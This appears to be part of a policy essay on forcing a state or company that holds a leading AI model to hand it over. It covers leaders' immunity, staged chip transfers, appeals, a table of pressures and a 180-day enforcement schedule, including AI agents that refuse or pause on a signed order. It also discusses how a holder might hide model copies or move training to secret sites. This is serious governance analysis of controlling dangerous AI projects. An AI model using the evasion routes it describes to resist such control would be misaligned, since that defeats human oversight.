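The parties to an AI mandate could do better by settling the leaders' immunity before they grant the mandate. The legislature would pass the immunity into law, and so would each country where the leaders might live or travel. A completed legal act protects the leaders better than a promise. For example, President Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon a month after Nixon resigned in 1974, and no later prosecutor could undo the pardon, which covered federal crimes.

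The other parties could also place a deposit with a third party, which would pay the leaders if a government broke the agreement. Money is poor compensation for prison, but the risk of losing the deposit would discourage the government from prosecuting. National immunity does not bind the International Criminal Court, and the UN Security Council can only postpone that court's cases for 12 months at a time, so leaders who had committed atrocities could still be prosecuted there.

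Immunity should lapse if inspectors later find a hidden copy of the model, so that the leaders have a reason to disclose every copy. It should also become less generous the longer the holder delays, but some benefit, such as a limit on the sentence, should always remain. Otherwise a leader who misses the last deadline has nothing to gain by obeying.

### Giving up the lead in steps

Immunity doesn't help a holder that expects a rival to overtake it. The remedy is for rivals to accept limits while the holder gives up its advantage, in steps small enough that neither side loses much if the other cheats. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the 1991 START treaty, which reduced both nuclear arsenals in three phases over seven years.

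The holder can hand over chips in stages, which it can't usefully do with a model's weights. Suppose the holder has 60 of the world's 100 units of compute and its largest rival has 20. The holder transfers ten units at a time to the custodian, which keeps them switched off. After each transfer, the rivals have to show inspectors that their training runs are within the agreed limit. If a rival refuses after the second transfer, the holder still has 40 units, twice as many as the rival. If it had transferred 40 units at once, the two would already be equal and the holder would have nothing left to withhold.

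Steps that either side can reverse should come first. For example, the holder can pause training and suppliers can keep delivering chips, and both can change course the next day. The holder should delete its own copies only after the custodian has checked that the delivered model works. The limit on training could then rise for everybody at the same time, much as Finke envisages for a treaty that relaxes its limits gradually. A rival could still progress faster within the limit by finding better methods, so this would not protect the holder completely.

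The last step is the riskiest, because after it neither side expects anything more from the other. A continuing share of the profits reduces this risk. In MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, members receive profits in proportion to what they invest, and even countries outside the project receive some if they respect its limits. A former holder could receive a large share on the same condition. The payments would grow with the value of AI, and the other members could stop them if the former holder secretly resumed training.

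The parties might offer the former holder 40% of the profits but only 25% of the votes, so that it can't block enforcement alone. If enforcement requires two thirds of the votes, a former holder with 34% could block it without help, but with 25% it would need more than eight percentage points from other members. This differs from MacAskill's draft, in which votes follow investment, and from Intelsat, where the United States kept up to 40% of the vote. To prevent the other members from gradually cutting the former holder's profits, any change to its profit share should need its consent, except a suspension for a proven breach.

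### If the ruling is wrong

A holder's strongest argument is that the ruling is mistaken and obeying it would be catastrophic. The holder may be right, because its staff know more than any judge about what the next model can do and may have secret intelligence about a hostile project. If a state outside the agreement is two months from superintelligence, pausing for six months could let that state gain the power the mandate was meant to keep from it.

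However, a holder that only wants to keep power would say the same thing. Suppose the judges think there is a 10% chance that their ruling is a mistake. A holder that knows of a real danger will certainly warn them, and one that only wants to keep power will warn them, say, nine times out of ten. The warning should raise the judges' estimate only to 11%. They need evidence that an ambitious holder could not easily produce, such as intelligence that another country's agencies can confirm.

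If the danger is real, somebody may need to keep using the AI, but it need not be the present holder. A holder that says the danger continues is therefore more believable if it offers to let the custodian run the defences than if it insists on running them itself. This doesn't apply when the system is so complicated that only its builders can operate it safely, which is a reason for the custodian's staff to train alongside them before the mandate ends.

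The mandate could allow one appeal, with a decision due within 14 days of the ruling. During the appeal, training would stay paused, defensive systems would keep running, and nobody would delete anything. The appeal court could hear secret evidence in private and correct a factual mistake. Staff and AI agents would also know from the deadline when the legal argument is over. If the judges cannot agree in time, the ruling should stand, because otherwise a holder could keep control by dividing them.

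The judges will need technical advice. Finke discusses asking a council of experts to predict the overall chance of catastrophe, but warns that governments may weigh the risks differently and reject the answer. Narrower questions should work better, such as whether a particular country has enough chips to train a dangerous model. Even then, a court can't establish in two weeks what a future AI will do, and an appeal won't satisfy a leader who sincerely believes that millions will die if he obeys.

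Such a leader is more likely to comply if the world can respond quickly should he turn out to be right. The custodian could keep the model ready to run, and the parties could agree in advance to vote within a few days on granting a new mandate. They might well get some warning. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips and starts to build. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing from such an agreement. The parties would have far less warning if the outside state had already built its data centre in secret.

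The holder should not be able to escape the order by declaring an emergency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw if they cite extraordinary events. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

### Comparing the pressures

Once the holder has a safe way to comply, the ruling body has to decide which pressure to use first. The times below are rough estimates based on the cases already described.

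| Pressure | Time to take effect | Reversibility | Risk of escalation | As the holder's AI improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | Hours for a company; days to months for a government | High, since a higher court can suspend it | Low | Weaker, because breaches are easier to hide |
| Budget | Months | High | Low | Weaker, if the project earns its own money |
| Staff refusal | Hours to days, if enough people refuse together | Medium, since some staff may not return | Medium, if the holder arrests them | Much weaker, because the holder needs fewer people |
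| AI refusal | Minutes after a signed order | High, since a saved run can resume | Low, unless the AI runs defences | Weaker, if retraining or a new model removes it |
| Chip cut-off | Days for chips held abroad; a year or more for new supplies | Medium, since the holder may switch suppliers for good | High | Weaker, because each chip does more work |
| Foreign threat | Days to weeks once forces are ready | High for a threat, none for a strike | Very high | Weaker, because the holder's defences improve |

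All of these pressures weaken with time, so the ruling body should not wait for the mildest to fail before preparing the next. It should use refusal by the AI and staff on the first day, because it is quick and the holder will try hardest to remove it. Slow pressures such as the budget also have to start early. Sabotage and military threats should come last because they risk war.

The most important early result is whether training has stopped. If it has, the other parties can afford to be patient.

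### An illustration: 180 days with a state holder

This example uses the invented order described earlier, with day 0 on 3 March 2031. The holder is a state with two million chips, which make up 60% of the world's compute. Half of the chips are in several other countries. The state's government refuses to give up control, but inspectors are already in place.

| Day | Pressure | What the holder is offered | Sign that the step has failed |
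|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ruling body publishes the order and sends signed copies to the AI agents | Full immunity for leaders if they deliver the model by day 42, plus the share of profits | The government calls the ruling void or disconnects the inspectors |
| 1–2 | AI agents pause training, and staff refuse to restart it | Amnesty for staff who stop within 48 hours | Power use stays high, or new staff restart the run |
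| 3–17 | A court summons the responsible officials while the appeal proceeds | A private hearing, with nothing deleted | Officials do not appear, or the government rejects the result |
| 21 | The legislature refuses new money, and suppliers announce a cut-off from day 45 | Uninterrupted supplies if the holder meets the next deadlines | The government diverts other funds or stockpiles parts |
| 28–42 | Inspectors check the list of chips, and the custodian waits for the model | Return of part of the deposit | More than 2,000 chips are missing, or the fingerprints differ |
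| 45–73 | Suppliers stop deliveries, and host countries slow the chips on their soil | Full speed again the day after the custodian confirms it has the model | A host backs down, or the holder threatens one |
| 90 | The third party gives up the rest of the deposit to the other states | Limited sentences and a safe place to live | Senior officials remain united behind the leader |
| 120 | States threaten cyberattacks on any forbidden training run | An end to the threat once inspectors confirm a pause | Training moves to hidden sites, or the holder prepares to retaliate |
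| 180 | The parties decide whether to continue the pressure for years | The remaining terms stay open | The holder's computing power is growing again |

The chips abroad are the most useful pressure in this scenario. If the hosts slow them by 20 percentage points on day 45 and by another 20 each week after that, all one million will have stopped by day 73, and the holder will have lost half its computing power. The embargo on new chips does much less. At the growth rate described earlier, it would reduce the holder's share of the world's installed compute from 60% to between 42% and 54% by day 180, depending on how many of the new chips other countries could use.

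The budget would barely matter in this period. If the state's financial year starts on 1 October, as in the United States, existing funding lasts until day 212. The vote on day 21 is still worthwhile because suppliers and staff learn from it that the project may be unable to pay them in the autumn.

If inspectors find on day 2 that training is continuing, the hosts should start slowing the chips on day 3, without waiting for the appeal. They can restore full speed if the holder wins the appeal. The cyberattacks threatened for day 120 should target only a forbidden training run, and the states should announce that limit beforehand. The schedule excludes missile strikes because copies of the model would probably survive them.

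A holder that still has the weights and a million working chips on day 180 may keep them for a long time, and the dispute could last for years, as the one over Namibia did. The other states could keep the foreign chips switched off, combine their own computing power and keep the offer open for a new leader.

### How the schedule changes for a company

A company would face a much shorter schedule if its government supports the order. Anthropic shut off its newest models less than five hours after the formal order of June 2026. A court could start daily fines on day 1 and, by day 7, appoint an outside receiver to run the company. If staff kept the receiver out, police could arrest the executives and the electricity supplier could cut the power. The company could deliver its model by day 14 and most of its chips by day 30. This schedule would not include foreign military threats.

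The company's executives may worry about personal liability, but its shareholders mainly stand to lose money, so fair payment for the chips and the model would remove much of their reason to resist. The custodian should give all developers access to the model on the same day to keep a competitor from seizing the lead. The company may also fear that its government wants the monopoly for itself, and the custodian's independence is the best way to address that fear.

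This schedule fails if the government starts to protect the company. The warning signs would be a defence ministry asking the court for delay, police not carrying out the court's orders, or a new law exempting the project. The ruling body should then treat the government as the holder and switch at once to the longer schedule, counting from the first day the company missed a deadline.
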